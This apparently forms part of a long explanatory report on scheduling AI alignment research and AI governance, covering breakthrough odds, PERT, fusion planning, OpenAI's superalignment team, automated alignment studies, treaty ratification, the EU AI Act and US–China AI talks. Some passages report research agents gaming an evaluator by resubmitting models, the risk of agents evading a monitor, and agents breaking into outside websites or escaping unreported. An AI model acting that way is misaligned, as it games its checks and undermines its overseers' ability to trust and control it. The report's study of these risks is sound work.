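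The tests for the licensing scheme have no float and must be ready within the first year, so if they needed a breakthrough of this kind, the scheme would have about a 10 per cent chance of starting by month 37.

These chances behave differently from durations. A builder halfway through a two-year job has about a year left, but researchers who have failed for five years at a constant 10 per cent chance of success a year still face a median wait of 6.6 years. Planners also cannot add up medians along a path. If a plan needs two such breakthroughs in sequence, their medians add up to about 13 years, but the true median for the pair is about 16 years, and the chance of having both within ten years is about 28 per cent.

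The method may also not exist. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it does not, the chance of success within ten years falls from 65 per cent to 46, and the median time to success rises to almost 12 years. Ten years of failure would then raise the probability that it does not exist from 30 per cent to 55.

A constant rate is a simplification, since funding or a discovery in a neighbouring field can change the odds. The 10 per cent annual chance is also a judgement that nobody can check from one problem. But a forecaster who gives that figure to 20 unrelated problems should see about 13 of them solved within ten years, so forecasters can build a track record.

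### Several approaches at once

Parallel approaches to one problem are joined by OR links because only one has to work, so funders can improve the odds by paying for several. If three independent approaches each have a 20 per cent chance of working within three years, the chance that at least one will is 49 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the same factor decides whether all three succeed or fail, the chance is still 20 per cent.

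Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose all three approaches assume that a model's written reasoning reveals its real intentions, and this has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has an independent 40 per cent chance of working, so each has a 20 per cent chance overall. The chance that at least one works is 39 per cent. A fourth approach that makes the same assumption raises this to 44 per cent, and adding more such approaches could never raise it above 50 per cent. A fourth approach that does not depend on the assumption and has a 20 per cent chance of working raises the total to 51 per cent. Before adding a team, a funder should therefore ask what would make all the existing teams fail.

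### What PERT did for Polaris

The Polaris missile is the most famous case of scheduled research and development, and for years managers took its success as proof that PERT worked. Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, found that PERT had nothing directly to do with the missile's technical success. He argued that it protected the programme from outside interference as much as it helped anyone manage it. His account emphasises the bureaucratic strategies that the missile's supporters used to control a threatening political environment. The Special Projects Office cultivated PERT's reputation because it was useful for this. Technical managers stopped resisting PERT once they realised that the admiral in charge cared more about appearing to use it than about using it.

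Robert Hamilton, one of the practitioners in the 1990 interview, remembered someone making a similar point when he visited the office: the managers already knew their plans and problems, and PERT was exceptionally valuable for presenting the programme to Congress. His recollection is second-hand and decades old, but it fits Sapolsky's account. Both men in the interview also thought PERT was useful for planning, because it made people think through how tasks depended on each other.

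Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, reviewed Sapolsky's book forty years later and complained that research on project management had largely ignored it. He describes three functions of planning techniques: helping groups coordinate, winning legitimacy and trust, and helping people construct a predictable future. A date for solving alignment could serve all three functions without being a good forecast.

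Polaris therefore provides little evidence that a network can make research finish on time. It does suggest that a convincing schedule can protect a programme's budget, which may matter a great deal to researchers who need long-term funding.

### A fusion plan whose dates depended on money

In 1976 ERDA, the US federal energy research agency, published a plan for developing fusion power, which nobody had yet made work. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* set out five versions of a programme leading to a demonstration reactor, a plant that would show fusion could supply electricity commercially. The versions, called Logics, differed mainly in funding.

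| Version | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | An arbitrary level, for basic understanding | Perhaps never | – |
| Logic II | Growing, but new projects wait for money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Ample but limited | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Money is a secondary constraint | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
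| Logic V | All reasonable requests granted at once | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

From Logic II to Logic IV, a faster programme costs less because it has fewer years of operating costs. Logic V costs more because it builds much more at the same time.

The planners treated uncertainty more carefully than the dates suggest. ERDA warned against following the plan blindly and scheduled an assessment of each main design, which would rate its physics and engineering as good, fair or poor. The assessment of the leading design, a ring-shaped device called the tokamak, was due in 1979. If officials then waited until 1983 to choose the next machine, the demonstration reactor could slip from 1998 to 2004. Under Logic III, researchers would also test five less advanced designs in parallel and build larger experiments for the most promising. Engineers could estimate how long each machine would take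 to build, but not whether its plasma would perform as required, and the plan's summary gives no probability that the results would be good enough to continue.

Congress wrote the plan into law in 1980, but the government never carried out the law's provisions, according to Nuclear News (2002). *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* records large funding cuts in the 1980s and 1990s, and no major new American machine in the planned sequence after the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor. By 1995 the goal was a demonstration reactor by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040, the American Institute of Physics reported at the time. The target date for the demonstration reactor had moved back 27 years over the previous 19 years.

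Supporters of fusion can fairly say that nobody tried Logic III, so its failure to deliver by 1998 is weak evidence about the physics. But the physics was uncertain, as well as the funding. Three years after the plan appeared, GAO (1979) called fusion's commercial future unknown and told Congress not to rely on it to solve the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems. A planner has to multiply the two probabilities. If there had been a 30 per cent chance of steady funding for twenty years and, given that funding, a 50 per cent chance of good results on time, the 1998 date would have had a 15 per cent chance.

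*Reflections on Fusion's History* finds that scientific progress led to incremental budget gains at best, which did not restore the fusion programme's lost funding. It also finds that the programme's readiness when a political opportunity arose affected how much it gained. Alignment researchers therefore have a reason to keep projects ready to expand, since a frightening incident could suddenly make funding available.

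### OpenAI's four years for superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, though it admitted that it did not have a method for doing so. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over the four years.

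OpenAI set a partial exit criterion for the goal. Success would include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. This left the judgement to people outside the company, although OpenAI didn't say how much of the community had to agree. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success was uncertain, but gave no probability.

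OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, about ten months into the planned 48 and just after Sutskever and Leike left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team. They said it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

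One of Kahn's sources said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 per cent. The figure could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The company had described how outsiders might judge the research, but not how the team could tell whether it had received its resources.

The case is therefore poor evidence on whether four years were enough. It shows that a team can lose the resources it depends on long before anyone learns whether the science would have worked. Congress controlled the money in the fusion programme, but here the company that set the deadline also controlled the computing power, and the plan still went off course.

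### Who decides that a research target has been met

OpenAI's later targets are for AI systems that do research. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

OpenAI declared on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target, a research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged the result itself, based on "our measurements". An AI classifier rated the agents' success on real work, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The definition doesn't say how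 many tasks the system must complete or how much help it may have, so an outside judge could accept all of these figures and still disagree about whether the target had been met.

The company may still have been right, and it published more about its methods than most developers do. Its research staff now run agents for 3.1 standard workdays per workday of human labour, though that figure measures activity rather than discoveries. People still set priorities and choose which ideas to pursue.

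This target was also easier to schedule than superalignment. OpenAI was improving systems that already did some research tasks, and it could extrapolate from trends like the one METR found in task length. Researchers have no comparable trend for estimating how far they are from aligning superintelligence.

The 2028 target needs a stricter definition because OpenAI says an automated researcher might also do alignment research. If OpenAI again defines the milestone and does the measuring, it could declare the milestone reached before outsiders have any reason to trust the system's alignment work. OpenAI accepts that safety research may not keep pace with capabilities.

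### What automated research speeds up

Automated research already works well where a computer can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and submitted it to a separate evaluator, then tried again.

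The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea for each fault after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is still impressive given that the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

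Nearly all of this work consisted of choosing among candidate methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' proposals involved training the model on its own corrected answers, which builds on a published technique. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught these cases with a monitor, but they warn that an agent that tried harder to cheat might evade it and that their results may not extend to research without clear measures of success.

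Agents did much worse on open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original papers' authors graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

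The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both runs used less than half of the model budget. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which could do better.

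In alignment research, people may also be unable to tell whether an answer is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that judging a future system's safety involves tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. People must decide how far a test on today's models applies to a more capable one, and how to combine results that may all be wrong for the same reason. Training AI agents to produce research that people approve of leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. The agents may also share training data and even the same underlying model, so a thousand of them could all fail in the same way.

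Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument, not a demonstration, and it applies even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. If they are right, automation could bring forward the date when a safety case looks finished by more than it brings forward the date when the case is sound. A planner would see the milestone reached early and might release the system.

Present evidence supports a speed-up only for the checkable parts of alignment research. Suppose an alignment project needs six years of checkable work followed by four years of judgement. Making the checkable work ten times faster would cut the total from 10 years to 4.6, and even making it instantaneous would leave 4. When a method has yet to be found, faster experiments help only to the extent that they raise the annual chance of finding it. If they doubled that chance from 10 per cent to 20, the median wait would fall from 6.6 years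 to 3.1. If the field lacks ideas rather than experiments, the chance might hardly change.

### Research that needs unbroken time

Some researchers doubt that adding more people would help much with the hardest problems. They argue that certain ideas need years of continuous thought, because each insight reveals the next question and nobody can assign that question to a colleague in advance. If a solution needs ten successive insights and each takes at least six months, it will take at least five years, however many people work on it.

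The effect of a late start depends heavily on whether more teams can make up for the lost time. A team with a 10 per cent chance of success each year has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding within ten years. If it starts five years late, its chance by the same date is 41 per cent. Two independent teams starting five years late would restore the chance to 65 per cent, but a second team can't replace the lost years if the research can't be divided and depends on one line of thought.

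The argument is hard to test, because a problem that many people failed to solve may have needed uninterrupted time or may just have been difficult. It probably applies least to work like that of Chen and colleagues, whose agents started a new session for every attempt and kept only a file of notes. When the agents could not read one another's results, their improvement on sycophancy fell from 23 to 17 per cent of the possible gain, although this was a single run. Dividing the work succeeded there because every agent was trying to raise the same score.

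AI could in principle shorten a long line of thought by thinking faster than people do, whereas hiring more people could not. But the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which had six uninterrupted days, gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. Some experiments would also stay slow even if AI thought faster. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder faults will appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A funder who takes the argument seriously would pay a few people to start on such problems now, even if a much larger budget were likely in five years.

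## Can political agreements be scheduled?

Research into a missing method fails when nobody can find one, but diplomacy can fail even with a workable text, because a government may understand the text and still prefer not to sign it. The licensing schedule allowed 18 months for the law, which assumed that a legislature would meet a set deadline, and a treaty may have to wait for several legislatures.

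### Why consent does not behave like work

Extra staff can finish a treaty's technical annexes sooner, but they can't make a head of government accept foreign inspectors. Agencies with deadlines in an executive order answer to the person who set them, but sovereign states have no such superior, and any state whose consent is necessary can stop the process. Trade ministers opened the Doha round of world trade talks in 2001, and more than a decade later Moser and Rose saw no end to it in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*

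Publishing a date can also change the outcome of a negotiation. A negotiator who learns that the other side needs a deal by December can hold out for better terms until the last week, whereas announcing a reactor's opening day doesn't change how long it takes to deliver. A date helps when both sides would lose by missing it, as when an existing treaty is about to expire.

Governments often agree quickly after a shock, such as a war scare or an accident, but agreement becomes harder to get as attention moves on. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year has a one-in-eight chance of opening a 12-month window in which rival governments would agree. The chance of at least one window within ten years is then 74 per cent. If a treaty needs 18 months of work and nobody begins until the shock, governments miss every window. If specialists have already done 12 of those months, the remaining six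 fit inside any window. The early work therefore raises the chance of an agreement from zero to 74 per cent, even though it doesn't make a window more likely.

Specialists can prepare the draft text, definitions, technical annexes and standards in advance, and train inspectors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is one example of such preparation. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and a preparatory commission recruited and trained inspectors before the convention entered into force in April 1997, so inspections could begin that June. Nobody can prepare in advance a leader's decision to accept the burdens of an agreement, the final trade of concessions or a parliament's vote. Prepared work also goes out of date. For example, a draft that limits training runs by computing power needs new numbers whenever algorithms improve.

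### From signature to compliance

Signing a treaty is usually the first of four steps. By signing, a state endorses the text and takes on a duty not to defeat its purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, usually after a domestic vote. The treaty enters into force when it meets a condition in its text, such as a certain number of ratifications. The last step is compliance, which is whether states do what the treaty requires.

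A planner who records a treaty's entry into force as success can misjudge whether countries comply with it. The United States never ratified the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, which it signed with the Soviet Union in 1979, but both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986. When the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975, the Soviet Union had ratified it but was secretly building the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

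Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work* summarises research on whether treaties achieve their aims. Writing for Democracy Without Borders, the researchers conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement mechanisms, and could do harm. They also report that studies of ratification found much smaller effects than studies of treaties overall, and that studies of entry into force found none. The findings on ratification and entry into force are weaker evidence against legal formalities than they seem, because governments and companies may change their behaviour earlier, in expectation of the legal date. They still suggest that planners should measure compliance directly.

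### What the durations look like

*Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a compilation of 50 agreements by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, gives figures for the time between agreement and entry into force.

| Agreements | Number | Median ratifications required | Median years to entry into force | Mean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 29 | 5 | 3.56 | 4.13 |
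| Other subjects | 21 | 20 | 1.86 | 3.42 |

In the second group the mean is almost twice the median, so a few agreements must have taken far longer than the rest. That group was faster, although its agreements typically needed four times as many ratifications. The subject and the willingness of governments probably matter more than the number of countries. The sample is small and not random.

A treaty that has not yet entered into force has no such duration, so these figures leave it out. Data from the Union of International Associations (UIA) give an idea of how many treaties may be missing: 10 of 53 treaties between American states had not entered into force by July 1984. If one treaty in five never enters into force, only 40 per cent of all treaties will have done so by the median time for the successful ones.

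Officials do estimate how long particular treaties will take to come into effect. In a Canadian parliamentary hearing on openparliament.ca, a witness said that nine parties had to ratify a convention before it would bind everyone. After going through the Japanese, American and Russian procedures, the witness estimated that this would take about three years, and added that even two to three might be optimistic.

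The rule for entry into force can matter as much as the speed of each country. Suppose every country takes two years on average to ratify, with the same chance each month. A treaty that needs all nine of its parties to ratify will take 5.7 years on average to enter into force. One that needs any nine of twelve will take 2.5 years, because it doesn't have to wait for the three slowest. This is another case of merge bias, and negotiators can remove much of it when they write the rule.

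### Three histories

Negotiations vary even more than ratification. The four treaties in these histories took between nine months and six years to negotiate.

| Treaty | Talks open | Signature | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | Still waiting |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
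| Intermediate-range missiles | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 |

In the test-ban talks, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued for years about inspections. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven visits a year to Soviet territory to examine suspicious tremors, and the Soviets would allow three. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had meanwhile given the American and Soviet leaders a reason to want an agreement. When negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963, they avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests, and finished in ten days. That figure understates how long such a treaty takes, because the Americans and British had proposed a draft partial ban the summer before, which had no effect until the politics changed but was then ready to use.

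The comprehensive nuclear test ban has the opposite problem. It can enter into force only after 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors, have ratified it. In 2025 nine of these ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United Nations (2025) counts the treaty among those close to universal participation, with a footnote that it has not entered into force. An organisation in Vienna has meanwhile built most of the 337 planned monitoring facilities, so the means of verification were largely ready while required ratifications were still missing.

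Negotiators chose the 44-state rule because a ban without the nuclear powers would have meant little. But the rule created a very long AND link. If each of the 44 states had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would do so was only about 10 per cent. A rule requiring any 40 of them would have had a 93 per cent chance of being met, but it would also have allowed the treaty to start without the states that mattered most.

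The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments first adopted a framework, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, in which they promised to cooperate but set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Talks on limits took nine months, and governments signed the protocol before scientists had established the cause of the Antarctic loss. Signing did not depend on that finding because governments promised to review the limits as evidence came in, and they tightened them in 1990 and 1992. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest American producer, DuPont, had accepted the idea of international limits in 1986. In March 1988, nine months before the protocol entered into force, DuPont announced that it would stop making the main ones.

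The protocol needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. This rule guaranteed that the treaty would cover most of the problem without naming any state that had to join. An AI treaty could use a similar rule based on shares of computing power. However, if the United States held more than a third of the total, it could still block the treaty by itself.

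The treaty on intermediate-range missiles came quickly after a long deadlock. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, as American missiles arrived in West Germany. Talks resumed in 1985, but Moscow refused any deal on these missiles unless Washington also limited its research on missile defence. On 28 February 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, dropped that condition. He and President Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December, just over nine months later. Within three years of its entry into force, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

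A forecaster in 1984 had no sound way to date Gorbachev's decision, since he was not yet in power. But the forecaster could reasonably have estimated how long a treaty would take once Moscow dropped its conditions, perhaps a year, because both delegations knew the missiles and the remaining disputes. A plan can therefore assign political consent a chance per year, as it does for a missing method, and give ordinary durations only to the work that follows. For example, if consent has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, and drafting, ratification and first inspections then take two years, the treaty has about a 57 per cent chance of operating within ten years, because consent must arrive within the first eight.

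### The AI Act and its missing standards

Scheduling can fail even for legislation within one jurisdiction, which should be easier to schedule because the legislature can set the date itself. The European Union's AI Act is an example. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or control the safety of machinery. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which are technical documents written by European standards bodies. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply.

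| Step | Original date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission requests the standards | 22 May 2023 | – |
| Standards bodies deliver them | 30 April 2025 | Late 2026, as the bodies' target |
| Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties begin for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission sensibly made its request more than a year before the Act became law, but this meant that experts began writing standards for a text that legislators were still changing. The original plan gave them 23 months to deliver the standards and left another 15 months before the first duties applied. In that time the Commission had to check the standards and publish references to them, and companies had to adapt.

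Standards bodies work by consensus among national delegations, so this step required political consent as well as drafting. The bodies had to turn fundamental rights into instructions for engineers, with few earlier standards to copy. The Commission extended their deadline to August 2025, and they missed that too. To save time, they adopted emergency measures in October 2025 that let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowed publication without a separate final vote.

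If the standards arrive at the end of 2026, they will be 20 months late. The EU has moved the first duties back by 16 months, through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. This leaves 11 months between delivery of the standards and the first duties, down from the original 15. If the Commission needs three months to check the standards and companies need six to apply them, the new schedule has two months of float, compared with six in the old one. A further slip of three months would again leave companies too little time to apply the standards before the duties begin.

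The Omnibus was on the critical path. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. Another week of argument over any part of it could have left companies legally bound by duties that nearly everyone in Brussels expected to postpone.

Supporters of the delay think the legislature was right to correct its schedule, which had placed a step before the steps it depended on. Without standards, each company would have had to interpret general duties for itself, with no assurance that a regulator would agree. Large companies can pay lawyers to do that more easily than small ones can. Some governments had also failed to appoint their supervisory authorities on time, so enforcement would have varied widely between countries.

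Critics reply that companies could still meet their duties without the missing standards. Harmonised standards are voluntary under the Act, and companies may show compliance in other ways. The law also contains an OR link, because the Commission may write "common specifications" that give companies the same legal presumption of compliance if the standards bodies miss their deadline. The Commission proposed a delay instead. Its spokesman had publicly ruled one out as recently as July 2025, after dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. Companies that believed him and prepared early paid for work that their rivals could put off.

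Whether a company prepares or waits depends on whether it expects the legislature to postpone the deadline again. Suppose waiting saves it €300,000 if the date moves and costs it €700,000 in rushed work if the date holds. It should wait if it estimates the chance of a delay at more than 70 per cent. The EU had already postponed its law against products from deforested land twice, and each postponement gives companies a reason to raise that estimate. If enough companies wait, many will be unprepared when the deadline arrives, and legislators will find it harder to refuse another extension.

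The repair was probably justified, because by late 2025 nobody could have produced good standards in time. But the critics are right about the earlier failure, since the slippage was visible well before the first deadline passed and the Commission could have started on the fallback then. Under the Commission's original proposal, stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027. Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates, which companies find easier to plan around. A conditional start ties the duties to the work they depend on, but it rewards delay by anyone who helps to write the standards and would rather not face the duties. The December 2027 limit reduces that reward, so the Commission's version looks like the better schedule, although it could have given companies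 as little as six months' certain notice.

### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

Most plans for an AI treaty begin with consent from the United States and China. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

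The American and Chinese statements differed even on when the next meeting would take place. The White House said the talks, which it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese statement called them an AI dialogue and said they would meet "in November", so an October meeting would have fit only the American statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

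The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue begins"), from 聯合新聞網, says officials later settled on 27 November but gives no source for the date. It also says US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed on 10 November that preparations had started. In late November, it was still unconfirmed whether the session had taken place.

The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government had said what would count as an "exchange", but if a conversation between leaders does, they met their date.

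The military understanding is hard to treat as a milestone. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who approves a thousand targets in one minute might satisfy one definition and not another. The understanding is, however, broader than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

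The incident channel is a more concrete project, and its steps can go into a network. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described them in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government first needs a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need dedicated technical staff. The channel needs both domestic systems, so it has to wait for the slower government. Negotiators could discuss the threshold in the meantime, using the summer's cases of AI agents breaking into outside websites as examples.

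A telephone line between two offices could open much sooner, but its value depends on those earlier steps. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. If an American company doesn't have to tell its government that its AI agents have escaped, the American official on the line may not know about the escape and so couldn't report it.

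Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could go ahead even with no treaty expected, as the seismologists' work did during the Cold War. The same Straits Times article quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

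Events outside the talks could narrow the opening further. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, although China's account promised more cooperation on AI. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), an analyst says Trump has had less room to deliver on agreements since the midterm elections of 3 November. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the tariff truce between their countries is also unsettled.

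## Judging maturity with technology readiness levels

If the American and Chinese governments agreed to limit AI, they would need equipment to check on each other, such as network taps that copy the traffic between AI chips. Before relying on the taps, they would want to know how much engineers had demonstrated so far, which technology readiness levels express as a rank. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) reproduces NASA's definitions of the levels. The table puts these in plainer words and adds an invented example of how each level might apply to a network tap.

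| Level | What someone must show | Example for a network tap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles | Traffic between chips looks different when they are training a model |
| 2 | Someone has worked out a concept or application | A paper describes a device that copies the traffic for inspectors |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments prove the critical function | Software tells training from other work in recorded traffic |
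| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | A rough tap copies live traffic between eight chips |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | The copying unit handles full data-centre traffic while engineers try to slip data past it |
| 6 | A prototype system works in a relevant environment | A complete tap detects hidden training in a mock data centre whose operators try to cheat |
| 7 | A prototype system works in its operational environment (for NASA, space) | The prototype runs for months in a commercial data centre |
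| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | The production model passes tests that both governments have agreed |
| 9 | The finished system succeeds in actual use | Inspectors rely on the taps throughout a year of real inspections |

### From the laboratory to real use

Between levels 4 and 6, the technology moves from the laboratory to a relevant environment, meaning test conditions close enough to real use for the result to carry over. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) advises assessors to define this environment separately for each technology, based on the features of real use that could make the technology fail. For a network tap, the most important of these is an owner who wants to cheat, so a trial with honest staff would not justify level 5 or 6, even in a hot, noisy server hall. Under US law, a major weapons programme cannot enter full development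 until an official certifies, after an independent review, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. GAO accepts level 6 at that point but prefers level 7.

Between levels 7 and 9, a prototype becomes a product in regular use. The designers may have built the prototype by hand and stayed nearby to fix it, but a factory has to produce the final version and ordinary staff have to run it.

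NASA staff's recollections of how 19 aeronautical technologies progressed give some evidence that these two changes matter. Technologies that moved quickly through the first few levels tended to stay quick up to level 5, but their early speed was a poor guide to how long levels 7 to 9 would take. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this may be because a different organisation takes over after level 6. They also found that the time remaining until level 9 became much easier to predict once a technology reached level 6, as the standard deviation of that time fell from more than 10 years to 5.6.

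But most of that fall comes from one technology, the tiltrotor, which lets an aircraft take off like a helicopter and fly like a plane. The tiltrotor rose from level 1 to level 5 in six years and then took 22 years to reach level 6. The sample also includes only technologies that reached at least level 6, so it cannot show how many technologies never left the laboratory.

### An assessment in five steps

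In GAO's procedure, the programme manager first drafts a plan that states which definitions the team will use, what evidence will count and how the team will handle disagreements. The team usually has three to five specialists, who can ask for changes to the plan before they start.

In the second step, the team identifies the critical technologies, which are new or used in a new way and which the system needs to meet its requirements on time and within budget. In a network tap, the tamper-proof casing and the software that recognises training would probably qualify, but an ordinary power supply would not. Listing too many technologies diverts money from those that need the most work, while leaving out critical ones hides risks. In its 2015 assessment of the Columbia-class submarine, a $126 billion programme, the US Navy left out several technologies that GAO considered critical. GAO concluded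 that Congress might not have had full information about the risks as it committed more money.

The team then grades each critical technology. It agrees with the manager on what evidence would demonstrate each level, and checks whether the tested item and the test conditions were good enough. For the tap, it would check whether the people playing the cheating operators had the skills and equipment of a national intelligence service.

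The fourth step is the report, which gives each technology's readiness level and the evidence for it. Managers check the facts and respond in writing, and GAO wants the report to include their objections.

Finally, if the findings show that a critical technology is immature, managers can switch to an alternative, relax the requirements or plan further development. They need the report before the review that decides whether the project continues. The report must also be recent, because experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for only one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

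GAO wants assessors from outside the programme because people inside it have reasons to be optimistic. A manager may need a technology's promised performance to win funding, and a contractor may exaggerate its maturity before the government awards a contract. An outside assessment can also protect a manager whose superiors are pressing for an immature technology. But the programme manager often recruits the team, so outsiders may not be independent. GAO suggests signed statements of independence and, if outside specialists are scarce, a separate board to review the team's work. Negotiators might need such a board to review an assessment of network taps if most of the people who understood the taps worked for chipmakers or for one of the two governments.

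It is less clear that the assessment itself improves a project. *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution* (Kamp and Malalla, 2019) cites earlier research which found that the engineering work behind an assessment predicted a programme's performance, but the assessment itself did not. The main benefit of an assessment may be that it makes engineers run tests they would otherwise have skipped.

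### How well maturity predicts delay

The best-known evidence for readiness levels is GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), which examined 23 technologies in military and commercial projects. GAO's later guide gives the results for four of the products.

| Product | Levels at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche military helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
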